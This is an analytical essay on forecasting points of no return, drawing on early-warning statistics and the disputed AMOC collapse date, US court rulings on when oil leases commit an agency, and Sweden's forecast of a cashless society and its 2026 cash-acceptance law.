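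Weather constantly disturbs the ocean, so researchers can look for signs of slow recovery without a controlled experiment. If recovery is slow, much of last month's disturbance remains this month, so successive measurements are more alike, which statisticians call higher autocorrelation. New disturbances also arrive before the old ones have faded, which increases the variance of the measurements. For random disturbances of constant size, the variance is inversely proportional to the recovery rate.

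| Conditions (m) | Resting state (x) | Recovery rate | Variance, compared with m = 0 | Autocorrelation after one unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| −0.20 | 0.88 | 1.32 | 1.5 | 0.27 |
| −0.30 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 2.3 | 0.42 |
| −0.38 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 10.5 | 0.83 |

Most of the increase in variance comes very late. At m = −0.30 the system has covered 78% of the distance to the threshold, yet the variance has only slightly more than doubled. An analyst with few measurements could easily mistake that increase for chance variation.

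Two kinds of tipping give no warning through critical slowing down. Abrams and colleagues note that a large random shock can push a system out of a state that is still stable, and that conditions can change too fast for a system to keep up, even though its old state never disappears.

### A date for the Atlantic circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC, carries warm, salty surface water north. There the water cools, sinks and flows back south at depth. The salt helps the water sink, and the sinking draws more salty water north, so the circulation reinforces itself. Rain and meltwater make the water less salty, which weakens the circulation.

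Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, tried to estimate when the circulation will reach its threshold. Their method needs a longer record than the continuous measurements of the flow, which began only in 2004, so they used sea-surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 as a stand-in. They subtracted twice the global average temperature change to remove the effect of global warming.

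The Ditlevsens then calculated variance and autocorrelation in 50-year moving windows. Both had risen beyond their normal range by about 1970. To estimate a date, they assumed that the circulation is approaching a threshold like the one at m = −0.385 and that conditions have worsened at a steady pace since 1924. Near such a threshold, the square of the recovery rate falls at a constant rate. If the recovery rate drops from 1 to 0.7 in 70 years, for example, its square drops to about half and reaches zero after roughly 70 more years. This method gave a date of 2057. A second method, which fits the whole model to the data at once, gave 2065, with a 95% confidence interval of 2037 to 2109.

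Those are the corrected figures. In the April 2023 preprint, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen gave an interval of 2034 to 2128. The version published that July gave 2025 to 2095, which many reports repeated, including The Conversation's *Atlantic collapse*. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2024) explain in *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* that a coding error had moved the second estimate by eight years, and the journal published their correction in August 2025. The error was small compared with the width of any of these intervals. The *Peer Review File* (2023) shows that a referee had considered the paper important but thought it "ill-advised" to name a year by stating "around 2057".

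The Ditlevsens' calculations also indicate that the method leaves little time. With their parameters and a 50-year window, they could detect a rise in variance only from about 60 years before the threshold. But each result is dated to the middle of its window, so an analyst would have it only 25 years later, with about 35 years left. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found up to 250 years of warning in a climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

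### The reply

Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2026), in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time*, tested the estimate by changing its assumptions one at a time. They dispute the estimated date of collapse, but not that the circulation may collapse or may already have lost stability. One of them, Niklas Boers, had reported warning signals of a collapse in 2021.

The equation the Ditlevsens fitted contains a threshold whatever the data. Morr and colleagues replaced it with a more flexible form of the cubic equation above, which allows either a threshold or a smooth decline. (If the middle term were −x instead of +x, for example, the equation would have only one resting state, which would move smoothly as m changed.) The cubic version fitted the temperature record at least as well, and its best fit was a continued gradual weakening with no collapse.

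They then used this version to generate 1,000 artificial temperature records in which no collapse was coming and applied the Ditlevsens' method to them. The estimated dates still clustered around the middle of this century. This is the reply's most damaging result, because it means the method would probably produce a date like 2065 whether or not a collapse was coming. An earlier paper, led by Maya Ben-Yami in 2024, had found that the method could give a tipping date even for a system that cannot tip.

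The confidence interval was also too narrow, even if the method's assumptions are accepted. The Ditlevsens had added a penalty that discouraged low values of one parameter. When Morr and colleagues removed it, they obtained an interval of 2042 to 2834 with the original code and 2042 to 5108 with an improved version. In one simulation with a true tipping date of 3924, the original procedure's "95%" interval almost never contained that date.

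The temperature record has problems too. Ships took few measurements in the nineteenth century, and the compilers of the data set filled the gaps with values close to the average, which lowered the early variance. As measurements became more common, the recorded variance rose, even where the ocean itself had not become more variable. Data sets that filled the gaps in other ways gave dates spread over thousands of years. The estimate also depends on the choice to subtract twice the global warming. When the Ditlevsens subtracted it only once, as earlier researchers had done, their estimate moved from 2065 to 2123.

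After this reply, the 2065 date deserves very little weight. The case for concern about the circulation is stronger than the case for that date, because it does not depend on one temperature record.

### Other evidence of lost stability

van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, simulated a collapse in a complex climate model and looked for a warning sign with a physical cause. They chose the amount of fresh water that the circulation carries across the southern edge of the Atlantic, which reaches a minimum before the simulated collapse. Reconstructions of the real ocean suggest that it is heading the same way. When they tried the usual statistical signals on the same simulation, the results depended on which stretch of time they analysed.

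The path of the Gulf Stream may be a more visible sign. *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) describes an ocean simulation in which the current near Cape Hatteras jumped 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Satellites have recorded only a gradual northward drift there since 1993, and one simulation cannot establish how reliable the sign is.

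Climate models as a group are more reassuring. According to *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, none of the latest models assessed in the IPCC's sixth report had an abrupt collapse this century, although the panel expressed less confidence in this finding than before. However, *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) reports a loss of stability in the eastern subpolar North Atlantic in both observations and models. The models matched the observed signal only after warming beyond the Paris Agreement's goal, which suggests the real circulation may be closer to its threshold than the simulated ones.

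Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a collapse. RealClimate (2025) complained that a new paper seemed to show a more resilient circulation, although it described the same model behaviour that earlier studies had called a collapse. Forecasters therefore need to state how weak the flow must become, and for how long, to count as a collapse.

A system may also have more than two possible outcomes. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, describes simple models in which the overturning stops in one part of the northern Atlantic and continues in another. Simulations of Greenland's ice sheet have four stable states, including one with ice only in the north and one with ice only in the south. Slowing recovery might therefore precede a partial or a total loss, and researchers can't tell which from the statistics. To find out, they need a detailed model of the system, but warning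 signals were attractive because they seemed to work without one, a problem Lohmann calls a catch-22.

### Crossing the threshold and losing the way back

A system that crosses its threshold takes time to collapse, and it can recover if conditions improve soon enough. Climate scientists call such a temporary crossing an overshoot. Even a correct date for the threshold would therefore be earlier than the date on which the loss became permanent.

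In the equation above, suppose x starts at 1 with m = 0, and m then drops abruptly to −0.5. The upper state no longer exists, but x takes about 5 units of time to fall to 0. If m returns to 0 before then, x is still above the unstable state at 0 and climbs back to 1. If m returns later, x continues down to −1. A smaller overshoot leaves more time. If m drops only to −0.4, x takes about 17 units to fall to 0.

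The deadline also depends on how much people can repair. If they can raise m from −0.5 to only −0.3, the unstable state is at about 0.34 instead of 0, and x passes it after 3.9 units instead of 5. Two governments facing the same collapse could therefore have different deadlines if one can undo more of the damage to the surrounding conditions.

Abrams and colleagues conclude that briefly overshooting a threshold need not cause lasting change if the system responds more slowly than its conditions change. Ice sheets react slowly, so they may allow a longer overshoot than a system that responds within years. The margin is hard to measure, though. Lohmann reports that near the boundary, almost identical simulations can show the same warning signs and still end in different states.

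He also finds that when conditions change quickly, the warning signs may become clear only long after the system has passed its threshold. The system might still be able to recover at that point, but the warning would help only if society could reverse the conditions at once, and global temperatures don't fall that quickly.

### Why institutions are harder to measure

Applying these statistics to a court, a profession or a payment system requires a long record from a stable period, with frequent measurements made the same way throughout. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) notes that even ecologists rarely have records of the required length and quality, though large data sets have become more common in the past decade.

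A country that votes every four years, for example, produces only 12 results in 48 years. To detect a change in the variance of a measure such as turnout, an analyst might compare 12 elections with the next 12. The variance would have to rise almost threefold for the increase to be significant at the 5% level in a standard test. The comparison would also take 96 years, and few countries have kept the same electorate and voting rules for that long.

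Changes in record-keeping can also create false signals, as they did with the ocean temperatures. If a court switches from publishing yearly averages of its waiting times to monthly figures, the variance will probably rise even if the court works as before. Card payments and website visits are recorded far more frequently, but the data often cover only a few years and contain a strong trend that the analyst has to remove first.

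The method also assumes that conditions worsen slowly and smoothly while small random shocks continue. Institutions often change through a new law, a merger or a change of government, which can move conditions past a threshold in a day. Regular measurements up to the day before might contain no warning. Forecasts can also alter the outcome, since judges, voters or customers who learn that an institution is close to collapse may act to save it or hurry to leave.

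Nobody has observed a human-caused collapse of the Atlantic circulation, so researchers cannot check their method against earlier cases. Forecasters studying institutions do have earlier cases, because many countries have closed industries, changed payment systems or lost independent courts, and some of them later reversed the change. Forecasters can compare how far conditions had to improve before recovery began and how long people had to act.

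## Oil leases and US environmental law: when the power to refuse is given up

Since the 1970s, American judges have been determining when one kind of loss occurs. They can usually tell from the wording of a contract, so they need no long series of measurements. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before any major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement must report, among other things, any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" the action would involve. An agency that is unsure whether the effects will be significant first writes a shorter environmental assessment, and it can skip the full statement if it concludes that they will not be. NEPA does not forbid harmful projects, so an agency that has properly studied the harm may still go ahead.

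Read literally, the reporting duty covers physical things such as soil. The Bureau of Land Management's *Irreversible and Irretrievable Commitment of Resources*, part of a land-use plan, fulfills this duty with a table that lists erosion among the lasting effects and explains how slowly new soil forms. The bureau expected no such commitments for air quality or recreation.

Courts also used the phrase to set a deadline for an agency's environmental statement. In *Scientists' Inst. for Pub. Info., Inc. v. Atomic Energy Com'n* (1973), a dispute over a programme to develop a new technology, the judges held that an agency deciding when to write its statement must ask how far its decision closes off future options. They faced a difficulty like Collingridge's, since an agency that writes the statement too early has no definite plan to examine, but if it waits too long, the findings can't change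 anything. The courts decided that an agency may wait for better information as long as it can still say no. They call the moment it gives up that power the point of commitment.

### Two kinds of lease

In 1980 the Forest Service received applications for oil and gas leases in the Palisades, a roadless area in the national forests of Idaho and Wyoming. It wrote an environmental assessment, found no significant impact and recommended granting the leases without a full environmental impact statement. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, based its ruling in *Sierra Club v. Peterson* (1983) on what those leases allowed.

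Every lease required the company to get approval from the Interior Department before disturbing the surface. On land that the Forest Service considered highly sensitive, about 80% of the area, the lease also had a "no surface occupancy" clause, which barred the company from using the surface unless the Forest Service specifically agreed. On the remaining land, the department could attach reasonable conditions to a drilling permit but could not deny the permit. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, accepted the leases with the clause and appealed only over some 28,000 acres without it.

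The government argued that issuing a lease "involves no physical or biological impacts", that few leases lead to drilling, and that it would study each drilling plan as it was submitted. The judges replied that the finding of no impact depended on a "prophecy" that exploration would come to little. At the hearing, the government's lawyer spoke of "a very fine line between preclusion and strict control" but admitted that the government had never claimed it could prevent all development on the 28,000 acres. Partly because of this admission, the D.C. Circuit held that the department had made its commitment by issuing the leases, since it could no longer refuse all development.

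Under the court's test, an agency must complete its study before it issues the lease unless it keeps the power to block all activity until the company submits a plan for a particular site, and to reject that plan if the environmental consequences are unacceptable.

The Forest Service had defined highly sensitive land as land that exploration would "irreversibly" alter. It therefore kept its veto over that land and gave it up elsewhere. The court found an irreversible commitment only on the less fragile land, where the government had lost its power to refuse.

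The government's point that few leases lead to drilling is also weaker when an agency issues many leases. Suppose each lease has a 1% chance of leading to a well. An agency that issues one lease can reasonably expect no well, but if it issues 700, it should expect about seven. If the leases are independent, the chance that none of the 700 leads to a well is below one in a thousand.

In *Conner v. Burford* (1988), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, ruled on roughly 700 leases. The Bureau of Land Management had issued them for 1.35 million acres of two national forests in Montana, where grizzly bears and grey wolves live. The no-surface-occupancy clause covered all the land in only 57 of the leases and part of the land in about 500 others. Under a single lease, the government could therefore keep its veto over part of the land and lose it over the rest.

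On land without the clause, officials could impose only reasonable conditions that were "not inconsistent with the purposes for which this lease is issued". Because the leases were issued to produce oil and gas, officials could hardly use a condition to rule out production. The Ninth Circuit agreed with *Peterson* that selling such leases without an impact statement broke the law.

The trial judge had gone further and held that even the leases with the clause were a commitment, because officials might later remove it without a full study. The appeals judges disagreed. They reasoned that removing the clause would have the same effect as selling an ordinary lease, so it would need an impact statement first. Until the clause was removed, the company had only "a right of first refusal", meaning the first chance to drill if the government ever allowed it. The judges added that a court cannot assume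 agencies will ignore their legal duties. That presumption is reasonable for a judge, but a forecaster would want to know how often agencies had removed such clauses and what they had studied first.

### The argument that leasing can still be stopped

Another appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, accepted leasing without a full environmental impact statement in *Park County Resource Council, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture*. The lease required further approval and assessments before any drilling, as well as a survey for threatened plants and animals that could lead to a complete ban on using the land. On this view, leasing is a formality and the real decision comes later. The Bureau of Land Management (2025) cites a similar argument from 1993, when an Interior Department appeals board found that the Secretary of the Interior can suspend work on a lease to prevent environmental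 damage.

This position has practical advantages. Officials who wait can study an actual road and well, and they waste no effort on land that nobody drills. In the late 1980s, only about a quarter of federal onshore leases were producing oil or gas, according to a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

But the powers it relies on are narrower than a veto. An official who can ban drilling to protect a rare plant may have no power to ban it to protect a trout stream, and a suspension leaves the lease in force. *Peterson* required the power to refuse any proposal with unacceptable consequences. If a lease reserved that power, the *Peterson* judges would also have let the agency wait, so the two sides disagree partly about how much power these leases reserved. For leases that let the agency only impose conditions on drilling, *Peterson*'s argument is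 stronger.

### The stricter rule for endangered species

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 uses nearly the same words to forbid certain commitments temporarily. Section 7 requires an agency to consult government wildlife experts about whether its action might threaten the survival of a protected species. Under section 7(d), until the consultation ends, neither the agency nor a company seeking its permission may make an irreversible or irretrievable commitment of resources that would rule out reasonable alternatives. NEPA, by contrast, lets an agency make such a commitment once it has studied the effects.

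In *Conner*, the Fish and Wildlife Service said it knew too little about future drilling to assess the whole project, and proposed to consult again at each stage. According to the Department of Justice's description to the Supreme Court, the leases also had a clause that generally allowed the government to prohibit any activity likely to jeopardise a protected species. The Ninth Circuit still required a comprehensive opinion on drilling and production before any lease was sold. A lease could therefore satisfy NEPA because the government kept its veto, yet violate the Endangered Species Act.

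The trial judge had warned that if officials decided in stages, they might approve one road and then one well, each harmless enough by itself, while the bears' habitat disappeared through a gradual "chipping away". An agency that can veto every step may never use that power, because no single step seems to justify it.

### A promise to support a whale hunt

In *Metcalf v. Daley* (2000), the Ninth Circuit applied the idea of a point of commitment to a promise. The Makah, a tribe in Washington state, had hunted whales for 1,500 years and held a treaty right to do so, but stopped in the 1920s after commercial whalers had nearly wiped out the gray whale. When the gray whale came off the endangered list in 1994, the tribe decided to resume hunting and asked the US government to help it obtain a quota from the International Whaling Commission. In March 1996 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric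 Administration (NOAA) agreed in writing to propose one. It did not publish a draft environmental assessment until August 1997. That October it signed a second agreement with the tribe, and four days later it issued the final assessment, which found no significant environmental impact.

Two of the three judges concluded that NOAA had committed itself in March 1996. It could have made its promise conditional on the study's results but had not, so changing its mind might have breached the contract. The majority also thought that the promise had probably slanted the study. In the assessment, officials warned that any sign of withdrawing support would probably "plunge the Tribe into a difficult controversy with the United States".

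Judge Kleinfeld dissented, although he called the question close. He argued that the test in *Conner* was whether companies could start work without further approval. The Makah could not hunt until the commission had granted a quota and NOAA had issued regulations, and the second agreement no longer obliged NOAA to issue them. No court would have forced NOAA to keep its promise. He pointed out that the majority had found no error in the assessment. He warned that if judges penalised agencies for having a preference, officials would stop writing their preferences down.

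Kleinfeld's argument is stronger if only legal authority matters, but the majority's view is more convincing as a forecast. An agency that has promised its support, lobbied other governments and renewed the promise is unlikely to refuse at the last stage, even if it still has the legal power to do so.

The majority ordered NOAA to suspend the agreement and restart its environmental review, reversing a commitment the judges had just called irreversible. NOAA could not withdraw on its own without breaking its promise, but a court could make it start again.

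### The law since 2023

Congress amended NEPA in 2023 and kept the reporting duty but limited it to commitments of "Federal resources", which makes little difference to oil under national forests. According to Bloomberg Law's *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* (2025), agencies must now identify reasonably foreseeable significant effects and technically and economically feasible alternatives.

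The Supreme Court's May 2025 decision in *Seven County*, a case about an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin, changed more. The justices held 8–0 that the agency approving the line did not have to study separate projects upstream and downstream of it, according to ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). They also told lower courts to give agencies "substantial deference" on the scope and content of an impact statement, a standard that Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) describes as perhaps entirely new.

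The case was about how much a study must cover, whereas *Peterson* and *Conner* were about when it is due, and the justices did not overrule either. But the point-of-commitment test comes mainly from appeals courts. Two lawyers from the Pacific Legal Foundation note in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) that the Supreme Court has never ruled in favour of a NEPA challenge.

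Two other parts of the decision could affect leasing, both described in the law firm Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*. First, the justices reaffirmed that an agency need not study effects it has no authority to prevent. The government can prevent drilling by declining to lease, but once it has issued an ordinary lease, it could argue that it no longer has that authority and so need not study the effects of drilling. A study before leasing would then matter even more. Second, the justices said that a court that finds a study inadequate need not always cancel the approval while the agency repairs the study. Leases issued too early may therefore stay in force, and courts may be less willing to undo a commitment than they were in *Metcalf*.

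### Holding a veto and using it

With the *Peterson* test, anyone can read a draft lease and say, before the government issues it, whether the power to refuse will survive. Neither Arthur's model nor the Atlantic temperature record could give a forecaster this kind of advance answer. Two lawyers may disagree about what a clause means, but they know which words the answer depends on.

The test covers only legal authority, however. Under the working definition, a refusal also requires somebody willing to attempt it, and cost can prevent that. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, and Wegener examines when a leaseholder who is not allowed to drill could claim it. The prospect of a large claim may discourage an agency from using a power it clearly has.

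Suppose a company has spent $1 million by the time it obtains a lease, $8 million once it has explored the site, and $60 million once it has built wells and a pipeline. The agency can refuse at any stage if it repays what the company has spent, and it values the damage it would prevent at $20 million. Refusing is worth the cost after exploration but not after construction. Under the point-of-commitment test, nothing would have been lost, because the agency's legal power never changed. If the agency also had to pay for the oil, and exploration had found $100 million worth, refusing would be too expensive even before construction.

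The National Academies committee recommended that every onshore lease include a clause letting the agency stop work if serious harm outweighed the benefits of continuing. The agency would compensate companies for their direct costs in obtaining and developing the lease. It would keep its veto without having to pay for the value of undiscovered oil, but using the veto would still become more expensive as companies invested.

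The test can also put the date of a loss too early. A government that has issued an ordinary lease can sometimes buy it back, and many leaseholders never drill. The *Peterson* judges showed that the department could no longer refuse drilling on its own, but not that drilling would happen or that nobody could prevent it.

An agency can come under pressure to go ahead with a project even when no contract binds it. In *Thomas v. Peterson*, a 1985 case that the Ninth Circuit relied on in *Metcalf*, the Forest Service wanted to build a logging road before studying the timber sales. The judges objected that the finished road would make the service more likely to approve the sales, even if they would have looked like a bad idea before it was built. The service would still have been free to refuse, much as an office may be free to switch off an AI system after losing the staff who could do the system's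 work.

An agency's record of refusals is better evidence that it can use its veto than a clause in a lease is. If the agency has approved 200 proposals in a row, and each had the same independent chance of refusal, that chance is probably below 1.5%. The record could understate the agency's power to refuse, however, because companies may have withdrawn their worst plans before the agency could reject them.

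## Cash in Sweden: a dated forecast and what happened

Whether people can still pay in cash depends on thousands of shopkeepers, who each decide whether accepting it is worth the trouble, so no document can show it in the way a lease shows whether an agency can still refuse drilling. Niklas Arvidsson of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, Jonas Hedman of Copenhagen Business School and Björn Segendorf of the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, tried to calculate when Swedish shops would decide against cash. They predicted that the country would become cashless on 24 March 2023.

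### When cash stops paying for itself

Arvidsson, Hedman and Segendorf (2017), in *Cashless Society*, assumed that a shop accepts cash only while it makes a profit on cash sales. Some costs of handling cash stay much the same however little of it comes in, such as renting a safe. Others rise with the amount. Let c be the fixed cost per year, v the variable cost per krona of cash sales, and x the profit margin, meaning the share of the price that remains after the shop has paid for the goods. A shop with cash sales of r kronor a year then makes a profit on them of

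r(x − v) − c

This is zero when r = c/(x − v). If cash sales fall below that level, the shop would do better to refuse cash.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the fixed cost of taking cash is 30,000 kronor a year (about €2,800), and that the margin is 10% of cash sales and the variable cost 2%. The threshold is 30,000/0.08 = 375,000 kronor. At cash sales of 400,000 kronor the shop makes 2,000 kronor from taking cash, and at 350,000 it loses 2,000.

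For a shop with sales of 5.4 million kronor, 375,000 kronor is about 7% of sales, and for one with sales of 2 million it is about 19%. If their fixed costs are similar, small shops should give up cash first. Many small retail businesses have stopped taking cash, according to the Riksbank's *Payments Report 2025*.

The calculation matters only where shops are free to refuse cash. Cash is legal tender in Sweden, but a shop and its customer can agree to waive that rule, and a sign saying the shop does not take cash is enough to make such an agreement. Arvidsson and colleagues point out that central bank law overrides such agreements in Denmark and Norway. Swedish shops also may not charge extra for a particular payment method, so a shop that loses money on cash cannot pass the cost on to the customers who use it.

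When some shops stop taking cash, people carry less of it, and cash sales fall in the shops that still accept it. This is the feedback in Arthur's adoption model in reverse, and the researchers expected cash to lose its usefulness slowly at first and then faster.

### From a threshold to a date

To put numbers into the model, Arvidsson, Hedman and Segendorf surveyed members of two trade associations in April 2017. *När slutar svenska handlare acceptera kontanter?* ("When will Swedish retailers stop accepting cash?", 2018) reports that 741 of 6,787 shops (10.9%) sent complete answers. Of these, 97% took cash, but cash made up only 18% of sales. The answers suggested that a quarter of retailers might stop taking cash by 2020 and half by 2025.

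The researchers calculated the date separately, by projecting when the decline in cash use would reach the point where cash stops being worthwhile for the average retailer. In a 2018 interview with Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine, Hedman said that handling cash costs more than it earns once cash falls below 7% of payments.

A forecast to the day seems more precise than such data allow. According to the Riksbank, cash made up about 40% of shop payments in 2010 and 18% in 2017. If the share kept falling by the same number of percentage points each year, it would reach 7% in late 2020. If it kept falling by the same proportion each year, about 11%, it would reach 7% in 2025. The published date lies between the two, and seven years of data can't show which projection is right.

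The researchers also used the amount of cash in circulation, which had just fallen unusually fast, from 1.8% of GDP in 2015 to about 1.1% in November 2017. The fall then slowed sharply. The figure was 1.16% in 2020 and just under 0.9% in June 2023, according to the Swedish government's *Åtgärder för att stärka kontanternas funktionssätt* (2026), a bill on keeping cash usable. Part of the earlier fall was probably a one-off effect of Sweden replacing its banknotes and most of its coins between 2015 and 2017. Hedman recalled that people deposited the old money but did not withdraw all of it again. In 2017 he and his colleagues had called the short-term effect of the exchange ambiguous and the long-term decline strong.

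### Did it come true?

Whether the forecast came true depends on what "cashless" means. The World Economic Forum (2017) presented the forecast as a claim that retailers would no longer use or accept cash by 2023 "at the earliest". The researchers meant something weaker, which Hedman defined as a society where cash is not a generally accepted means of payment, so notes may still exist but people cannot use them "in the practical sense".

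Three months after the forecast date, 88% of shops still took cash, according to *Acceptans av kontanter som betalmedel* (2023), a survey of 300 shops by the retail trade federation Svensk Handel. But people were using it much less. The Riksbank found in 2023 that they paid cash for about one in ten shop purchases. By September 2025, only 5% of people had paid cash for their latest purchase, according to the dpa-AFX news agency report *Rolle rückwärts?* (2026).

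| Meaning of "cashless" on 24 March 2023 | Closest evidence | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| No shop takes cash | 88% took it in June 2023 | No |
| Most shops refuse cash | 88% took it in June 2023 | No |
| Cash is no longer worthwhile for the average shop | Cash share of about 10% in 2023, against a threshold of 7% | Probably a year or two later |
| People rarely pay in cash | About one purchase in ten in 2023 | Yes |

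The forecast therefore predicted customers' use of cash well but shops' acceptance of it badly. If the two Riksbank surveys are comparable, the cash share fell below 7% in 2024 or 2025, which is a small error for a forecast made so far ahead. But the latest edition of the shop survey, Svensk Handel's *Acceptans av kontanter som betalmedel* (2026), found that 85% of shops still accepted cash in April 2026, when the cash share was apparently already below the threshold.

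That 85% is probably too high for Swedish shops as a whole. Half the shops in the sample are grocers, and 95% of those took cash, compared with 75% of the other shops. If grocers made up only a fifth of all shops, the overall figure would be 79%. The Riksbank's survey, which the bill cites, also covers restaurants and hairdressers and found that 71% of businesses took cash. If 29% of businesses refuse cash, someone carrying nothing else would have trouble, but it would be odd to say that cash is not generally accepted.

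The researchers disagree in a later paper, *Old Soldiers Never Die* (Arvidsson, Hedman and Segendorf, 2025). Its abstract says they "identified that Sweden was cash-free on March 24th, 2023" and that the development "seems irreversible" because people prefer to pay digitally. They drew on public data and a survey of 741 merchants. The 2017 survey also had 741 usable replies, and replies from 2017 cannot show what shops did six years later.

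Petersén and Halldenius, two researchers at Lund University, also judged the forecast generously, saying it "didn't quite happen, but near enough". A former deputy governor of the Riksbank had predicted that Sweden would probably be cashless by 2025. Bryant (2025), in *Life without money in your pocket is not the utopia Sweden hoped*, called that "pretty much true", citing the one purchase in ten. These verdicts are reasonable about how people pay, but not about whether they could still pay in cash if they needed to.

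### Why shops kept taking cash

Retailers stopped taking cash much more slowly than they had predicted. They had expected a quarter of shops to stop by 2020, but that year 95% of grocers and 88% of other shops still took cash. By 2026, acceptance among shops other than grocers had fallen to 75%, but 78% of shops expected never to stop.

Arvidsson and colleagues assumed in their model that every cash customer would leave a shop that stopped taking cash, but in practice many would pay by card instead. If only one in five left, and card sales were as profitable as cash sales, the threshold in the earlier example would rise from 375,000 kronor to 1,875,000. Shops should then have given up cash sooner than the model predicted, which makes their persistence in accepting it more surprising.

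Another simplification works the other way. The model treats card sales as independent of the decision on cash, but the same person may pay by card on most days and in cash on others. Nearly half the people in the Riksbank's 2023 survey made at least one cash purchase a month. If the shop that sells 5.4 million kronor, with cash sales down to 250,000, refused cash and lost all of those sales, it would still gain 10,000 kronor, because it would lose 20,000 in profit but save 30,000 in fixed costs. That gain would disappear if annoyed customers also took card purchases worth more than 125,000 kronor elsewhere, which is only 2.4% of the shop's card sales.

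Businesses told the Riksbank that customer demand was their most important reason for accepting cash. Many also wanted to serve particular groups of customers or to be ready for a crisis or war. Businesses that had stopped taking cash most often cited the risk of robbery. The model can include robbery as a cost, but it has no term for a business's wish to be prepared for war.

About 40% of the businesses that refuse cash have never taken it. A survey of when existing shops plan to stop taking cash would miss the part of the decline that comes from new businesses opening without accepting it.

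### The case for keeping cash

In January 2024 the finance ministry ordered an inquiry into the position of cash, including its role in a crisis or war. The Riksbank supported the inquiry's main proposals. In *Introduce obligation to accept cash and strengthen banks' responsibility for cash* (2025), Riksbank governor Erik Thedéen cited cyber attacks and the recent power cuts in southern Europe as reasons people must be able to pay when the internet is down. The Riksbank also advises every adult to keep 1,000 kronor in cash for a week's basic spending, according to Fakti.bg's *Sweden to oblige supermarkets and pharmacies to accept cash payments*.

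The other reason was exclusion. In the Riksbank's 2023 survey, 31% of people said they could not manage without cash in society at the time. Petersén and Halldenius interviewed a woman who had saved up for a present for her grandchild. At the till, with the child beside her, she learned that the shop did not take cash.

In 2018, Hedman rejected the argument about outages. He said Swedish law forbids shops to sell without a working cash register, so they would have to close in a power cut even if customers had cash. This is a serious objection to relying on cash alone in a blackout, but it is weaker when the card network fails and the shop still has electricity and a working register.

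Sweden is also trying to protect payments without cash. In October 2025 the Riksbank, card companies and retailers agreed to allow offline card payments for food, medicine and fuel, aiming to cover disruptions of up to seven days. If that works, Sweden could recover the ability to buy food in an outage without reviving cash. It would do little for people who cannot use a card.

### The law of 2026

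A Swedish law that took effect on 1 July 2026, *Lag om skyldighet för livsmedelsbutiker och apotek att ta emot kontant betalning* (2026:769), requires grocery shops and pharmacies to take cash at staffed tills. The duty covers payments of up to about 5,900 kronor, a tenth of the official "price base amount", and up to 25 coins.

A shop is exempt if taking cash would make it impossible to keep the premises safe, or if it could not stay open because of the cost of handling cash. It may also refuse cash for a particular sale for an acceptable reason, such as a full till or signs of money laundering. The duty does not apply to petrol station shops, kiosks, wholesalers or shops with only self-service tills. The inquiry had wanted to include public charges, such as fees for healthcare and passports, but the government did not adopt this idea. It also did not adopt a general duty to accept cash,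 which only a few bodies, including the armed forces, had asked for.

The exemption for cost is much narrower than the threshold in the model. A grocer with cash sales of 200,000 kronor a year and the costs in the earlier example earns 16,000 kronor on those sales and spends 30,000 on handling the cash. The model predicts that such a shop will refuse cash, but the law requires it to accept cash and lose 14,000 kronor a year unless the loss would force it to close.

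But no authority checks whether shops comply, and those that don't face no penalty. A customer cannot sue a shop for refusing cash either, because the law gives the shop a duty but gives the customer no matching right. The Council on Legislation, a panel of senior judges that reviews bills, called the law ineffective, and also unnecessary because nearly all grocers and pharmacies already took cash. Rzeczpospolita's *Szwecja chce zmusić sklepy i apteki do przyjmowania gotówki* reports that the European Central Bank supported the aim but found the grounds for refusing cash too general and warned that the lack of supervision could weaken the law.

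The government answered that it wanted to act before acceptance fell. As fewer customers pay in cash, each cash payment costs a shop more. If a shop's fixed costs for handling cash are 30,000 kronor a year, each cash purchase costs it 6 kronor when there are 5,000 a year and 30 kronor when there are 1,000. Waiting would probably have made the duty more expensive for shops, and it is easier to persuade them to keep a cash drawer than to bring one back. This is a good reason to act early, but it does not explain why the duty should have no penalty.

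Some shops announced before the law took effect that they would not comply. One of the Coop chain's 800 shops will stay cash-free. It stopped taking cash after repeated robberies, according to Dagens PS's *Trots ny lag* (2026), so it may well be exempt. Ulrika Dahlin, the grocery trade's head of preparedness, complained that the law does not specify which security risks justify an exemption. Without supervision, evidence on compliance will have to come mainly from surveys. In April 2026, 95% of grocers took cash, and only a clear drop below that baseline would show that the law had failed to hold acceptance steady. A small rise would prove little in a sample of 150 grocers.

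### A right, a network or a habit?

The law mainly protected the cash acceptance that Sweden still had. It brought back little of what had been lost and did not restore a right to pay in cash. Grocers accepted cash as widely in 2026 as in 2020, and the inquiry found no pharmacy that refused it. Most of the decline happened in other shops, which remain free to refuse cash.

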